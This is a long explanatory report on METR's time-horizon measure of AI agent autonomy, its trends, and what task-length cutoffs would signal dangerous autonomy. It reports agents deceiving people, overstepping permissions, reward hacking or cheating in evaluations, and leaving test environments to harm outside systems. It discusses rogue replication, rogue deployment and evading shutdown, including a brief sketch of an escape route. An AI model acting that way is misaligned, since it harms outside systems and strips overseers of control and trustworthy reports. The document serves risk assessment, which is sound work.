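# Which task length and success rate would signal dangerous AI autonomy

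## What a time horizon measures and where it stands

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and work through a task without a person guiding each step. In 2023 the best agents could complete tasks that take a person a few minutes. By late 2026 they could complete software projects that take a professional days. Many AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measurements of what their models can do, and the best-known measure of a model's ability to work alone is the time horizon.

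A time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that an agent should complete at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Using time horizons as a warning sign requires a cutoff, which pairs a task length with a success rate, such as "a month at 50%" or "a day at 99%". A model could pass either of these cutoffs while failing the other.

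Most published horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as the evaluations arm of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent at the end of 2023. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which put 12 leading models from six years on a single scale. Ordinary benchmarks could not cover that range, because a test easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, is trivial for a 2025 model, and GPT-2 scores zero on a test that challenges the later model. The new scale instead uses the time a task takes a person, which can run from seconds to weeks.

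### From timed people to a single number

To set a human baseline for each task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and has them complete the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The baseline is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The researchers had no human timing for 21 tasks, so they estimated the length themselves.

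Agents then attempt the same tasks. Each agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. METR now runs each agent six times on each task, compared with about eight times in the 2025 paper. Software scores the attempts, and each counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the evaluators set a pass mark at human level. On the eight-hour research tasks, for example, the agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

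The longer the task, the less often agents succeed. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% down towards zero. Human time goes on a logarithmic axis, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty. In the version of Kwa and colleagues, the probability *p* that an agent completes a task is

*p* = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) ), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

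where *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are two numbers that the evaluators fit separately for each agent. They choose the pair that makes the recorded successes and failures most probable, after giving less weight to tasks that have many near-siblings in the suite. For a task of length *t* = *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off on either side. Horizons at other success rates come off the same curve: Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at any rate *q* as the human time at which the probability of success equals *q*.

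METR's launch evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve. With logarithms to base 2, β is about 0.56, and the formula predicts success in about 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and about 26% of attempts at eight-hour tasks, which take a person a full working day. The predicted success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping to zero past the 50% horizon.

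The logistic shape is a modelling choice, and Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested it on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Human time turned out to be a good guide to how hard a task is for an AI, but an uneven one. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time adds almost no difficulty. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For a cutoff of days or weeks at 50% this is mostly history. It matters more at high success rates, where the horizons of quite recent models still fall in or near the flat stretch, and where a small change in the success rate can therefore move the horizon a long way. (METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons only; a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones.)

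### Common misreadings

A time horizon is measured in the hours a person took to do the same task, so a 10-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 10 hours. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write in one pass what a programmer would build up by trial and error. A company's announcement that its agent worked for 30 hours without a break is not by itself evidence of a 30-hour horizon, because a person might have finished the same work in three.

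METR measures task length by how long the work takes skilled people who have never seen the project, whom it likens to new hires or freelance contractors. On a small set of real repair jobs on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. A time horizon of "one week" therefore implies far less work than an experienced employee would do in a week.

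Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. On METR's definition, solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. The parts of a long task must depend on each other so much that it couldn't be split among many people working in parallel. METR's example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before. A cutoff of a week or a month would therefore miss some harmful activities that consist of many short jobs, such as writing ten thousand fraudulent emails that take a few minutes each.

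The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting the agent try again would help with the mixed group but do little for the tasks it always fails.

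The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### The task suites

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to measure models from before 2023, which could do little else. HCAST supplies 97 tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. In a 9-minute example, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a 56-minute one, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. RE-Bench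 adds seven machine learning research engineering problems, each rated at eight hours.

By the end of 2025, the leading models could do most of the tasks in METR's earlier suite. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description, the human completion time or both for another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have completion times measured from people doing the task, and the other 26 have estimated times.

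The revision showed how much a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR re-estimated 14 models, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had also moved to different testing software, but it attributed only a small part of the shift to that. Most of the new values lay within the old margins of error, so the changes did not indicate a mistake. Still, GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour cutoff without any change to the model, so a cutoff is incomplete unless it specifies the task suite.

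METR's latest revision, dated 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suites, along with some open-ended tasks that call for judgement, where models do worse. Most of the human times in this suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Timing a week-long task properly requires several professionals to give up a week each, and some of them will fail. The scale therefore rests on measurement for short tasks and increasingly on expert opinion at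 the lengths where people now want to set thresholds.

### Current horizons

The table covers models from GPT-5 to the newest one with a reported horizon. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Suite and date of the estimate | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original suite, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 25 min |
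| GPT-5, re-estimated | 1.1, January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1, March 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 1.1, May 2026 | at least 16 h | – | 3 h 6 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1, June 2026 | 11 h 18 min | – | – |
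| GPT-6 Astra | New suite, November 2026 | about a working week (some 40 h) | – | – |

The last row is based on press reports. Faisal, relaying The Information, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but gives no success rate. The figure is probably a 50% horizon, since that has always been METR's headline measure. A week is about a quarter of a working month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours. The figure also comes from a different suite than the rows above it. Given that difference and what happened to GPT-5 in January, the increase from Mythos Preview can't be treated as an exact ratio.

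The confidence intervals matter as much as the horizons. METR computes them by randomly resampling the task suite thousands of times, repeating some tasks and attempts and omitting others, and recalculating the horizon each time. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its 50% horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks, so it varies widely between resamples. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The low end matches the central estimate for its predecessor, and the high end is longer than a working week. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. For the same reason, METR labels every estimate above 16 hours on the 1.1 suite as unreliable, including Mythos Preview's.

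Small statistical decisions also affect the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January estimates in the table predate the correction, so they may be somewhat high compared with the later rows. News reports from that winter often use uncorrected figures.

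All these intervals treat the human times as exact, which they are not. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without that assumption. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. But if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, this systematic error would put every horizon off by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because when many people fail a task, the times of those who succeeded understate its length. On this evidence, a published horizon is accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is not precise enough to support a cutoff stated to the nearest hour.

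### How fast horizons double

The growth of horizons is better established than their level. When METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, with time horizons on a logarithmic axis, the points fall close to a straight line. That is the signature of exponential growth, and the slope gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon of the best models doubles. METR's estimates have shortened:

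| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

The first row gives the doubling time of seven months that people still often quote. It averages over a slow early period and a faster later one. Kwa and colleagues already suspected this, because o3, the newest model in their study, lay significantly above the long-run trend line. Newsroom America gives four months as the finding of METR's original plot, but the 2025 paper found seven, and four matches METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023. The newest estimate, 3.6 months, falls between the two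 that METR gave in January for different starting years, so it is hard to read as either a new acceleration or a slowdown. It does show that growth continued when METR introduced much longer tasks. The earlier suite could not have settled this, because few of its tasks were still long enough to challenge the newest models.

The slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons that define it, because some errors affect all models alike. If METR happened to pick tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would move the whole line up but leave its slope the same. Kwa and colleagues found errors of this kind and therefore trusted the trend more than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler reached the same view from the human times, where no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. One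 possible bias could not be tested for lack of data. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope would be wrong.

The choice of tasks is a larger worry than either of these. Changing from the original suite to version 1.1 cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and METR thinks this is probably because the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a larger difference when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to well-known open-source programs. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. They suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's time labels, which are for an engineer who already knows the code and may understate how long the easier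 repairs take a newcomer.

Time horizons grew at almost the same pace whether measured at a 50% or an 80% success rate. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, though the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

Even people close to the data have underestimated how quickly time horizons grow. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up. An estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March Cotra was calling the forecast much too conservative. Press reports put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra in November at a working week, or about 40 hours.

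## Naming the danger that the threshold should flag

A 40-hour horizon indicates how hard a software task an agent can complete about half the time. It doesn't show whether the agent is safe or dangerous, and most tasks of that difficulty are harmless. METR's examples of projects that would take an expert more than 20 hours include a program that tells people when and where to go stargazing. An agent could complete every project on that list without threatening anyone, while a weaker agent might do serious damage if its owner gave it unrestricted access to a company's servers.

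Choosing a cutoff has to start with a threat model, a specific way an AI system acting on its own could lead to catastrophe. The threat model determines how much connected work the agent must complete, how often it can fail without the plan collapsing, and whether people will be trying to stop it. A time horizon helps show whether an agent meets the first two requirements, because it gives the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate. It is little help in judging how the agent would handle opposition, because METR's test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody, such as a fraud investigator, is working against the agent.

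### Three routes to catastrophe

One of the three threat models METR used in 2025 was the automation of AI research. METR set the threshold at AI systems that make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that otherwise start a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. METR worried that the speed-up could cause harm indirectly, by creating or worsening many other risks if someone stole the resulting models or the developer handled them carelessly.

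Research projects often last weeks or months, so this route requires agents that can complete long tasks. The agents need almost no ability to withstand opposition, because the developer wants them to succeed and supplies the computers, the data and the staff to correct their errors. A single failure loses some time but does little other harm. Reliability still matters because people who must work ten times as fast have very little time for corrections.

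METR defined rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to run independently of people, and to evade shutdown. This ability depends more on reliability and on coping with opponents than on the length of any one task. Many of the steps might be short, but the operation has no natural end, and people are trying to stop it throughout. A mistake that a colleague at a company would fix in five minutes could expose the whole operation.

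The remaining threat model was sabotage inside an AI developer by agents the developer already uses for its own work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the risk of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic had rated this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage may take very little work, because the agent already has access and one small change could be enough. The hard part is choosing a change that matters and keeping colleagues from noticing it. A long horizon is a poor warning sign for this danger, since an agent with a short one might be able to make the change.

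METR assessed sabotage when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025 but mostly left it out of its next report, in November. METR was finding it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and it thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer. It still checked whether the model might have tampered with the evidence for the evaluation. For the other two threat models, METR kept a simple argument that both are precursors to AI taking over from humanity, so the risk of takeover is probably low if AI systems can neither greatly speed up research nor survive on their own.

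### The 20-hour judgement

The clearest published link between a time horizon and a danger is in that November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, about what the trend predicted. METR focused more on what OpenAI might develop over the next six months. Its aggressive projection of the trend gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it believed most other projections would stay below 20 hours. METR judged that even this level was below what a model would need to pose catastrophic risks through research automation or rogue replication.

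An agent at that level would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so the agent would fail more than one time in five at day-long tasks such as building an expert player for an unfamiliar board game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well short of this. In METR's tests, it and an earlier version together made five attempts at the stargazing program and five at a text adventure game, and all ten failed.

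METR's argument about research starts from the cost of checking. Suppose agents take over a share *s* of the researchers' work, and checking the results takes people a fraction *c* of the time that doing the work would have taken. If the agents' own running time costs the researchers nothing, then

speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − *s*) + *s* × *c* )

If agents do all the work, researchers become ten times as fast when checking it takes a tenth of the time they would need to do it themselves, and five times as fast when checking takes a fifth, however capable the agents are. If agents do 90% of the work and checking takes a tenth of the time, researchers become 5.3 times as fast. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents to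 do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight, which is implausible if they fail a fifth of their day-long tasks.

This argument is good as long as people do the checking themselves and do it thoroughly. A developer could hand much of the checking to other AI systems, or check less and accept more errors. Either would lower *c* even if the horizon of the agents doing the work stayed the same. The 20-hour judgement therefore depends partly on how developers choose to work, which no test of a model can measure.

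For rogue replication, METR's reason was that an agent trying to stay hidden from the police and fraud prevention teams would have to be robust and reliable at operations much more complex than the test tasks. For both routes, METR also argued that agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings, so a measured 20-hour horizon would overstate what an agent could do in practice.

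METR judged that horizons below 20 hours were too short for catastrophe through research automation or rogue replication, but it did not judge that longer horizons were long enough. The report is consistent with a dangerous level of 25 hours or of 2,000. The 20-hour figure came from a forecast, not from an analysis of what either route requires. METR then asked whether a model at the top of the forecast would be dangerous.

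METR's judgement also assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. It relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's training, which METR did not verify. METR warned that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without either precursor, especially through sabotage. A 20-hour cutoff used today therefore marks the point beyond which one published reassurance no longer applies.

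### What METR concluded in 2026

The best models reached that range within a year, from Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 to GPT-6 Astra in November. METR's conclusions from those months show which of its 2025 reasons still held.

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It examined the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. This differs from rogue replication because the agents start inside the company and can use its computers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut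 it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The split arose because agents' abilities were uneven. On tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR's 2025 argument about opposition therefore still held, because agents could do much longer tasks than before but had not become equally good at dealing with people who want to stop them. A cutoff for rogue replication based only on task length would not capture this difference.

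METR also looked at motive, which a time horizon does not measure. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial test scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. Agents have already left test environments and harmed outside systems, at a time when no published horizon was much longer than a week. A developer that waits for a long horizon before restricting its agents' access will therefore act too late to prevent such harm.

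In June, METR (2026) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The time horizon contributed little to this conclusion. METR estimated it at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated, and considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also wrote that limited capability was still a more important barrier to catastrophe than good alignment (a model reliably pursuing what its developers intend), but it expected alignment to matter more as models improve.

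By then METR had already criticised treating full automation as the point at which to worry. In May, METR (2026) found inadequate support for Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little risk through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. A cutoff meant to flag full automation would miss that speed-up too.

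METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September reflected this concern. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its researchers. Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and the company described the external testing as consistent with this. The external testing is weaker support than it may seem, because METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's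 policies.

About six weeks later, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this claim was less certain in the private version of the same report, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

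METR now organises its work on loss of control around three questions, set out in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*: whether a developer's incidents and training give cause for concern about alignment, whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating the developer's research. These questions concern the developer and its agents together. An outsider can't answer any of them from published time horizons alone, although a long horizon is a reason to ask them.

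### Twice the progress is not ten times the researcher

Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

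The public part of the evidence is a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look faster than it was.

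METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role at the start. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmark figures alone are compatible with a much smaller acceleration, so anyone who accepts the factor of two has to trust METR's reading of data that it could not publish.

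Even if the estimate is right, it is not a fifth of the way to METR's tenfold threat model, because the two numbers measure different things. METR's 2025 definition concerns how fast researchers work, while its 2026 estimate concerns how fast the models improve. Several such quantities appear in discussions of Anthropic:

| What has become faster | Estimated factor, autumn 2026 | Where the estimate comes from |
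|---|---|---|
| Improvement of models on well-specified tasks | about 2 | METR's assessment |
| Improvement of training methods | 2 to 3 | Cotra's inference from METR's estimate |
| Researchers' work, with every activity sped up equally | about 10 | Cotra's inference from METR's estimate |
| Employees' own work, as they rate it | about 12 | Informal staff polls, reported by Brinsa |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how doubling the pace of model improvement could mean about a tenfold increase in research labor. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better training methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and growth in computing power stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor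 and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra assumes that methods must improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor. She then raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

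Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and was giving a personal view, calls the result very uncertain. Squaring magnifies any error in the starting number. With the same equal shares, and before allowing for ideas running out, an overall factor of 1.3 implies that researchers work about 2.6 times as fast, while an overall factor of 3 implies 25 times. METR considered both overall factors possible, so we cannot tell from its assessment whether the tenfold line is far off or has already been crossed.

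More direct evidence about researchers is thin. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis that others at METR disagree with, concluded that eight times as much code of the same quality would imply that researchers were more than twice as productive overall. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the stricter test of whether the company would be just as happy with no AI and staff who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. It concluded that Anthropic's AI systems were very unlikely to be that useful. The later staff polls gave a much higher number, but METR treated them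 as very loose evidence, and people can feel much faster at their own tasks while experiments still wait for computing power.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might come soon. This finding counts against the idea that the tenfold line has been crossed in the way METR imagined in 2025, when it expected a tenfold speed-up to require nearly full automation of engineering. If Cotra's estimate is right, either that automation has largely happened while people still direct the most important work, or researchers can become ten times as fast with less automation than METR expected.

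Anthropic's own threshold is based on how fast capabilities improve, so it doesn't require converting models to researchers. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

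The cutoff depends on which of these definitions is used. If the danger is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, it may already have arrived when the longest published horizon was about a working week, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer ones. If the danger is research with almost no human involvement, the evidence from Anthropic suggests a cutoff with a longer horizon, a higher success rate or both.

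## Choosing the length: a day, a week, a month or years

The task lengths proposed for a cutoff range from two hours of human work to years, partly because the cutoffs serve different purposes. A developer should start preparing when an AI reaches a short cutoff and have finished by the time it reaches a long one, when it could take over the work of a whole staff. METR's 20-hour judgement falls near the short end, though it was a reassurance and not a proposed cutoff.

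### Two to eight hours

Anthropic once used tasks of a few hours as an early warning. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined two dangerous levels of ability in AI research. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The higher level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically speed up the growth in computing power and efficiency behind new models. Testing for a whole job is hard, so Anthropic allowed itself to rule out both levels by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint. A model reached the checkpoint if it could complete, on its own, "a wide range" of software engineering tasks that each take a person two to eight hours.

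A model that can't finish an afternoon's programming can't do a researcher's job, so failure is strong evidence that this particular danger is still some way off. Success is much weaker evidence, as Anthropic explained when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. A model that passes such a "rule-out" test doesn't necessarily have the dangerous ability, but the test can no longer exclude it.

Tasks of this length are short enough for people to complete within a day, so evaluators can time them properly, and long enough to include real work. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could stand alone as commercially relevant projects take around an hour, and an eight-hour task is a valuable software project. One of their examples is making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

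Reaching the checkpoint committed Anthropic to fairly little. By then it aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's files from theft by attackers without government backing. It would also publish a progress update and begin testing for the two full thresholds. A critic in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the first version had been stricter. According to the critic, that version placed a model in the ASL-3 category if it was capable of various precursors of autonomous replication, and Anthropic had since downgraded these to a checkpoint without explaining why.

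The policy gave no success rate for the checkpoint, so the tests had to supply one. Anthropic set it at 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, and the model scored 23%. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, Anthropic reported two tests with different pass marks:

- On 42 of the harder SWE-bench problems, the model had to solve more than half. It solved 16.6 on average, or 40%, and stayed below the line.
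- On a single task, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, it had to succeed in 20% of attempts. It succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33%, and Anthropic stopped using the task to rule anything out.

Neither test matched the wording of the checkpoint very well. Anthropic chose SWE-bench problems that it expected to take more than one hour, so some may have taken less than two hours. That is acceptable in a test meant to rule out an ability, because a model that fails at easier problems would presumably fail at harder ones too. But a pass would have left the longer tasks largely untested.

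Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 problems, or 47%, which Anthropic described as just below the threshold. In January 2026, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range. The curve through METR's 50% and 80% horizons predicts success in 66% of two-hour tasks, 55% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. If "a wide range" means most tasks of a typical length in the range, the model had reached the checkpoint, even though it fell a couple of problems short on Anthropic's own test.

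By then the tests for the next threshold, AI R&D-4, were also nearly too easy to be informative. Opus 4.5 beat the pass marks on most tasks in one of Anthropic's research suites and scored 0.604 on the other, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each spent over two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. Half said it had at least doubled their productivity, but none believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The early-warning checkpoint had still not formally been reached. This did little harm because Anthropic had begun testing for AI R&D-4 without waiting for it, but a developer that had waited would have started too late.

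The current thresholds no longer use task length. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts research as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. A separate threshold, for sabotage, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and deceiving people. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, a description that fits the old checkpoint.

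A task length of a few hours was a reasonable early warning threshold in 2024 and 2025. The leading models have now passed it, so it is useful only to developers whose models are further behind.

### A working week

The argument for a week is that a skilled person can finish a self-contained project in 40 hours, with no manager and no long-range plan. One task in Anthropic's research suite is about this size. The agent must write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for a new and somewhat unusual programming language, using only a specification and some test cases. To pass, the compiler must handle 90% of the complex cases, which Anthropic estimates would take a person 40 hours to achieve. Claude Opus 4 averaged 9% on those cases. Half a year later, Opus 4.5 reached 69%, which still fails. Few people could use a compiler that mishandles almost a third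 of difficult programs.

Someone worried about rogue replication could argue that a first escape would take about forty hours of work, though that figure is a guess. The agent would have to copy a model's files out of a company, rent computers under a false identity and get the model running on them. Keeping the copy running afterwards has no fixed length, but an agent that couldn't complete a week of connected work would be unlikely to reach that stage.

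But models have come close to this level without becoming independent. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, yet METR found in October that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. From its tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had expected that once models could solve short, well-scoped research tasks, they would be limited by much longer tasks and by the need to work effectively with people and organisations over much longer periods. Its staff had noticed that the model was excellent at well-specified tasks but lacked an employee's sense of the overall goal.

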